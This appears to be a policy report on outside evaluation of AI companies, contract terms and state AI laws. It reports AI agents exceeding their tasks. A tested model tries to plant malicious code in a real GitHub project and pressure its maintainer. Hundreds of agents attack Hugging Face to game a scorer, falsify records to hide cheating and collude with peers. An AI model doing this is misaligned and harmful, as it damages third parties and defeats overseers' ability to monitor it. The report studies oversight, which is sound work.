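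## What outside researchers have gained by working with the companies

Researchers who work with an AI company can see more than its published documents, but they usually accept limits on what they may examine and report. The arrangement is worthwhile if they learn something important that the public could not have found out otherwise, and more so if the company then fixes a problem they found.

### Rivals testing each other's models

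In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange. With some safeguards outside the models switched off, Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped with misuse or tried to preserve themselves, and whether they could undermine safety tests. Both companies published their results on August 27.

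Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model when they tested each other's. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Praise for o3 is more believable from Anthropic than from OpenAI. But each company knew the other was testing its models too, which gave both a reason to be gentle.

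Other researchers could have found much of this themselves, since anyone could use the models. But they would have lacked the companies' in-house tests and permission to switch off safeguards. OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-5, which it had launched in the meantime, was much less prone to some of the problems, such as flattery. GPT-5 came out so soon after the tests that they probably contributed little to the improvement.

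### Government testing

The US and British governments both have institutes that test new AI models. The American one, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since their agreements of August 2024. In July 2025, OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. That access helped the testers learn how the product worked, and after its release they found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Other security researchers or criminals might eventually have found the same flaws.

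In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic let the institute run the model without its usual cyber safeguards. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had left the model connected to the real internet, as it usually did in such tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

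In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. AISI published an account on August 4, and both AISI and Anthropic published longer studies on October 23. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the record, it began the attack 83 percent of the time. Three other models did so 0 to 13 percent of the time. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after learning that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

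The project's maintainer could have noticed the malicious code without AISI's help. But only AISI and Anthropic had the records showing where it came from and could measure how often the model would do it again. AISI's own set-up also contributed to the harm, and the institute no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet by default. The test came too late to inform Anthropic's first decision about who should have the model, because a limited group of American organisations already had access by the end of June.

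Companies still decide whether either institute can test a model, and neither institute can block a release. The US government has other powers, though, and in June 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model over national security concerns. Kumari reports that Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls later that month. The White House accord relies on private auditors, so it does little to strengthen government testing.

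### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gave outsiders their closest look yet at how an AI company's agents had gone wrong. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data that the researchers had pointed out.

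By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although it had first seemed that they wanted the test's answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and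 unethical, but joined anyway, partly to help their "peers". METR also found small falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, left by agents testing ways to hide cheating from the scorer.

Hugging Face could trace the intrusion through its own systems but could not see the agents' reasoning. OpenAI described parts of the incident in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and later published its own report, which drew on METR's work. Without METR and Redwood, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the transcripts contained.

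The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that PHASEONE in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. In a two-day investigation, they would have missed this and might have given a misleading account of how the agents coordinated.

Even six days left large gaps in the investigation. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and these excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation should cover both questions and could take weeks or months. Some readers complained that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing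 an independent investigation. Their complaint about the scope was reasonable, though OpenAI did provide far more data than it had at first.

Three people could not read all the data, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR said it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it.

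METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has written risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and asked METR to criticise them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the first, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR, and both organisations revised their documents during the review.

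Anthropic continued to revise its reports in response to the reviews. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had revised it after METR read the first. In May, METR found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to change that report too. The public could have criticised the published arguments, but not compared them with the evidence Anthropic withheld.

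In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a more critical verdict on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Anthropic had argued that its models probably lacked the ability to do serious harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it was wrong. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

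The outside researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

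Another discovery came before METR had seen the evidence. In July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It had every reason to make the first search thorough, since it was going to publish the results, but it noticed the omission only while preparing records for an outsider.

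METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, on its longest assessment of Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing staff to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving them roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help with the research was a large part of the reason. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Members of METR's team disagreed with each other about some of the findings.

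Outsiders could have compared the scores of Anthropic's released models over time, but they could not have seen scores for unreleased models or learned how much the company's researchers were relying on AI. The finding was also awkward for Anthropic, because Dario Amodei had called for slower progress while METR was still collecting data.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what had caused the speed-up would help others go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and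 Anthropic have seen.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI's ability to automate research. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

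### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Investigations like these depend on employees who are willing to talk. About a month after METR published its Hugging Face report, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped with the investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations in detail. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers'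 letter and would still bring in outside evaluators.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said others had left OpenAI under suspicious circumstances before them.

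Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that they worked on safety, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. People disagree about whether the three shared something they shouldn't have, and whether OpenAI would have fired them for it if they had been less outspoken. Outsiders can't settle either question, because the evidence is the information OpenAI says it needs to protect.

Both accounts could also be partly true. The leak OpenAI alleged was about a model design that posed the danger Korbak had been warning about. A company may see such a design as a valuable secret, while an evaluator sees it as one of the most important things to know about. An employee who mentioned it to METR could be both giving a safety warning and breaking a confidentiality rule.

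Evaluators learn less under either account. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping outsiders understand its risks, and their former colleagues will be less candid with the next evaluator. If OpenAI is right, cooperation with METR led to a breach of confidentiality, and other companies have a reason to share less and to supervise every conversation. Even an employee who believes OpenAI may become more cautious, because the company has not explained publicly what the three did wrong.

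Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors show that it has not given up on outside evaluation. But the agreements limit which staff the assessors may speak to, and a company could want that limit either to prevent leaks or to keep its critics away from evaluators.

### Whether the findings reduced risk

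Some partnerships have led companies to improve their monitoring. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found gaps, and OpenAI later extended that monitoring. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. These changes probably reduced risk a little, because a company with better monitoring is more likely to notice misbehaviour early. They were also a smaller sacrifice for the companies than delaying a model would have been.

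Knowing about a danger has been much less useful when the remedy was expensive or unclear. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, warned that AI agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Less than two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on such tasks. METR had accurately described the general problem to OpenAI, but this did not prevent the attack.

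Later decisions followed the same pattern. OpenAI released Astra despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic did announce its six-week delay less than a month after METR reported how fast the company was moving. The report may have contributed to that decision, but Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September.

Descriptions can still reduce risk indirectly, by giving governments, employees and investors better grounds to act. McCandlish and METR now broadly agree that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so a lawmaker no longer has to choose between a company's claim and a critic's guess. METR's two autumn assessments are more worrying together than separately. In October it judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and in November it found that their capabilities were growing twice as fast as before.

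## Which contract terms make a partnership produce safety gains

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not study how OpenAI's training had produced the agents' behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover it. They had accepted that limit before they saw any data. In autumn 2026, evaluators negotiated new agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had promised outsiders the kind of access an employee has, but the agreements had very different terms.

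### What each side wants

A respected evaluator gives a company credibility, expertise and early warning of problems its own staff missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists similar benefits, including protection against blind spots and greater trust in its safeguards. Anthropic has a further reason to work with evaluators, which is that it can't publish everything it knows about its models because attackers or competitors could use some of it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company will instead show this information to outsiders, who can publish their conclusions about the risks.

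Evaluators want information they can't get elsewhere, some influence over what the company does, and the right to publish what they learn.

Both sides can get many of the benefits of a partnership without making AI any safer. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its write-up. OpenAI could then point to an independent test, and METR got an early look at an important model. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

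METR had mainly been measuring how well the model handled software tasks, so it would be unfair to blame METR for not predicting the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Someone who tests only the model also can't see the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model.

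A partnership reduces risk if the evaluator can find something the company didn't know or wouldn't have disclosed, and if someone then acts on it. METR's early work with AI companies rarely met either condition. Confidentiality agreements kept the work private, and according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, nobody formally expected the results to influence a release.

### What the evaluators asked for

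Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

In an open letter on September 18, 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked companies to give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board. They said companies should redact only for a limited time, and only to protect things like security, privacy and intellectual property. They also asked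 for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

METR proposed its own terms on October 14. It wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. It also thought outsiders running experiments on an unreleased model should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

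According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both been asking for much more control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a later Reuters story carried by CNA, one source said that a company's most valuable secrets can also be evidence of how risky a model is, which leads to disputes over redaction. Another said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the day after METR published its proposals.

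### The two agreements

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's, because it also involves six people and Apollo published its terms in some detail. The table draws on reports by CNA, Mother Jones, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and Zvi Mowshowitz.

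| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| Access to systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, but not the company's Slack |
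| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, but can't freely use what staff tell it |
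| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Disclosing limits | METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's other agreements are even narrower in some ways. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader study. Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's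 findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Apollo's narrow scope is partly its own choice. Nearly seven weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommended that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. One claim Apollo will examine is that OpenAI's models have never tried to subvert the company during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove that, whereas an investigation with no specific claim to test might not settle anything. Apollo will also study whether training encouraged subversion, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do.

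A more worrying omission, which Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had listed this check first among an embedded evaluator's duties. Without it, OpenAI could do well in all four assessments and still ignore its own rules about when to release a model.

Anthropic's terms also have a serious gap, because METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed centred on a model design that could have made AI reasoning harder to monitor. If Anthropic adopted a similar design, METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

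METR gets better terms from Anthropic than from OpenAI, so differences in evaluators' negotiating skill can't explain the gap. Anthropic had publicly named METR as a suitable evaluator, and offering it much less than promised would have been embarrassing. Other organisations get worse terms from Anthropic, which is creating three levels of access. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

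Some evaluators have accepted weaker terms than their own leaders asked for. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, and SecureBio's head of engineering for AI both signed the September letter in a personal capacity. The signatories called editorial control a minimum, but SecureBio doesn't have it. Accepting weak terms may still be reasonable if the alternative is learning nothing, but a company has little reason to improve its offer when another evaluator will accept it.

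### Altman's pledge

On September 12, Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems, matching Amodei's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the November agreements fall well short of that pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none had access to Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

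Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its tone calls for some caution, but its description of the limits on Apollo comes from Apollo's own announcement.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro reports that some assessors' access includes source code and training data. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for an independent audit but not employee-like access.

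The critics are right about what Altman's words mean, since an employee doesn't usually need approval to discuss work with a colleague. Still, OpenAI called these agreements a first phase and has described some of the next one. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and more information about how tests affect release decisions. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR review its monitoring more broadly, though they haven't settled the scope. If the next agreements are no broader than the present ones, it will be hard to believe that OpenAI still means to keep the pledge.

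### What employees can tell an evaluator

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off part of its monitoring for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It has to find independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitoring records, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

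The rule has some advantages. An engineer may misremember or know only half the story, and a formal confirmation is much stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. OpenAI would also find it harder to deny something it had confirmed in writing.

But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what someone said and may be able to guess who said it. Employees also can't easily approach Apollo in private. According to Boise State Public Radio, if someone OpenAI hasn't approved gets in touch, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them.

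These terms came weeks after the disputed dismissal of Korbak and two colleagues. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote in October that people still at OpenAI were "afraid to speak" and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Employees with these fears are unlikely to speak frankly under such terms.

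Von Arx argues that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators can ask for any record they know about, but they may need an employee to tell them about others. METR's proposal for private interviews would solve most of this problem. Anthropic's encouragement to staff is promising, but an employee who fears being fired may also want a written promise of protection.

### Publishing and redacting

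Publication rights have improved quickly. Anthropic still had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had started work before the new agreement. It didn't use the veto, and under the new terms METR no longer has to rely on Anthropic's restraint.

Companies can still redact, but an evaluator may be able to tell readers in which direction a company's public account is wrong. METR did this in its November report on Anthropic's speed, which was separate from the embedded work. Although METR had to leave out its more detailed estimates, it could say that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

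An evaluator that can't describe the limits of its work may do more harm than one that publishes nothing, because readers will assume a clean report covered everything. METR said its report on Anthropic would openly describe the scope, access and limitations of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo also plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

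### Paying the evaluators

On the day the evaluators published their letter, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

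Accenture doesn't meet the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Since Accenture helps other businesses use AI, a damaging report about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

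Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the evaluation. The letter doesn't forbid this, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what the evaluator finds. Anthropic said money from a shared fund or the government would be better, but neither exists yet. That is a fair reason for paying an evaluator directly, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose one with so much other business to lose. Under Anthropic's own later criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it assesses. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but losing Anthropic might matter more to the managers who run the joint business group.

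For now, METR has more access than Accenture and stronger publication rights, so it could contradict an Accenture report that was too favorable to Anthropic. The arrangement would be much more dangerous if Accenture were Anthropic's only evaluator.

The public should not treat Goodfire's work for OpenAI as an audit. Goodfire will mostly be helping OpenAI's researchers fix their models, which is useful work that Mowshowitz compares to contracting. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is a sign of independence.

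METR has fewer financial conflicts. It relies on donations, takes no payment from the companies, and raised around $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. If a company ended that access, METR could still pay its staff, but it would have much less to study.

METR's personal ties to AI companies are harder to avoid. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) praises this openness but argues that METR staff would often have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to evaluate it, and many of them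 have worked together, so an evaluator with no such ties might also have less expertise.

### Bank examiners

Gyges, like Karpf, rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

METR's team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of rotating resident examiners. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week". Krell welcomed the access too, and thought of it as a pilot.

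Even a large team with legal powers that METR lacks can be too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how the New York Fed supervised banks. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who often deferred to the banks they oversaw and staff who were afraid to speak up. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned about this kind of capture.

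The same thing could happen at Anthropic. METR's six employees will share offices with people they like, depend on them for explanations, and may one day apply for jobs there. Rotating staff would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. A second evaluator could also notice when the first had become too sympathetic. This is one reason the September letter asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them disagree in public.

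METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners must keep most of theirs confidential. Publishing gives other researchers a chance to notice if METR's conclusions are weaker than its evidence warrants. That makes the right to publish even more important for an evaluator with no legal powers.

### The terms that matter most

Private conversations with staff are probably the most valuable thing an evaluator can get, as long as the company can't punish employees for them. The right to publish without a veto and to say what the company withheld is almost as valuable. Without that right, an evaluator may discover a danger and be unable to warn anyone. The evaluator also needs enough time and freedom to follow up on what it finds. METR corrected an important misunderstanding about the Hugging Face agents only on its third visit to OpenAI, and a fixed scope might have ruled out the question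 that led to the correction.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is better than OpenAI's with Apollo on nearly all of these points, but neither evaluator can stop a release. Apollo warned in its principles that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A contract could require the company's board to hear from the evaluator directly and to answer serious findings in writing before a release. It could also require a delay if the evaluator found that a promised safeguard was missing. Of these terms, the required delay would burden a company the most and would best show that it meant to act on bad news.

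A company that breaks the present terms would mainly lose credibility. If Anthropic cut off METR's access after a harsh draft, METR could announce it, and employees, customers and investors would have good reason to suspect that Anthropic was hiding serious problems. That might hurt Anthropic, which has built its reputation on caution. But it would still have Accenture, and many customers might not notice that one independent evaluator had replaced another. Other evaluators could make the penalty larger by refusing to take METR's place.

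OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lasts four months, so OpenAI can let it expire and end Apollo's access without breaking any promise to Apollo.

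## What public pressure, lawsuits and legislation have achieved

A law is the most durable thing critics can win from an AI company. OpenAI can let its agreement with Apollo expire, but it can't opt out of a state law. Laws also usually take the longest to win. California's legislators needed two attempts and more than a year and a half to pass their first law on frontier safety.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

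State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and allowed the state attorney general to sue them for breaking the rules.

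OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic negotiated instead, asking Wiener to drop a planned new agency and to let the state punish companies for harm they had caused, but not for poor precautions beforehand. Wiener gave it much of what it wanted, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom still vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for anything risky.

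Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around their report. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill requires large developers to publish their safety policies, disclose their risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a small part of this, because California may accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

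Confrontation led Newsom to consider AI regulation, and negotiation decided most of the wording of SB 53. Without SB 1047, he would have had no veto to explain and little reason to commission a report. But SB 53 contains no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no outside audit and no duty to be able to shut a model down. Most of the duties that survived were ones the leading companies had already promised to perform. Wiener's concessions in 2024 also show the limits of bargaining with one company, since they weakened SB 1047 without preventing its veto.

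SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached, so the law has probably changed what the public can read. It did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in six months later.

### Later laws and attempts to override them

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its first version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53 by removing the ban and cutting the fine to $1 million. The law still goes beyond SB 53 by requiring developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

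Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Wiener had tried and failed to require audits in 2024. A provision that fails in one state can evidently pass in another, though this one took two years and the first audits are still more than a year away.

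Opponents of state laws have also used lawsuits and threats. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comment on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. The privacy group replied that the FTC had no such power.

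The bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June became the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, after Democrats had won Congress, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Safety advocates who refused to trade away state laws in 2025 may therefore get a federal law without giving up the stronger state ones. However, Trahan's proposal is not yet law, and someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

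### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a whole community and not just particular victims. Bonta could have sought fines under SB 53, but a nuisance claim can lead a judge to order a company to change how it works.

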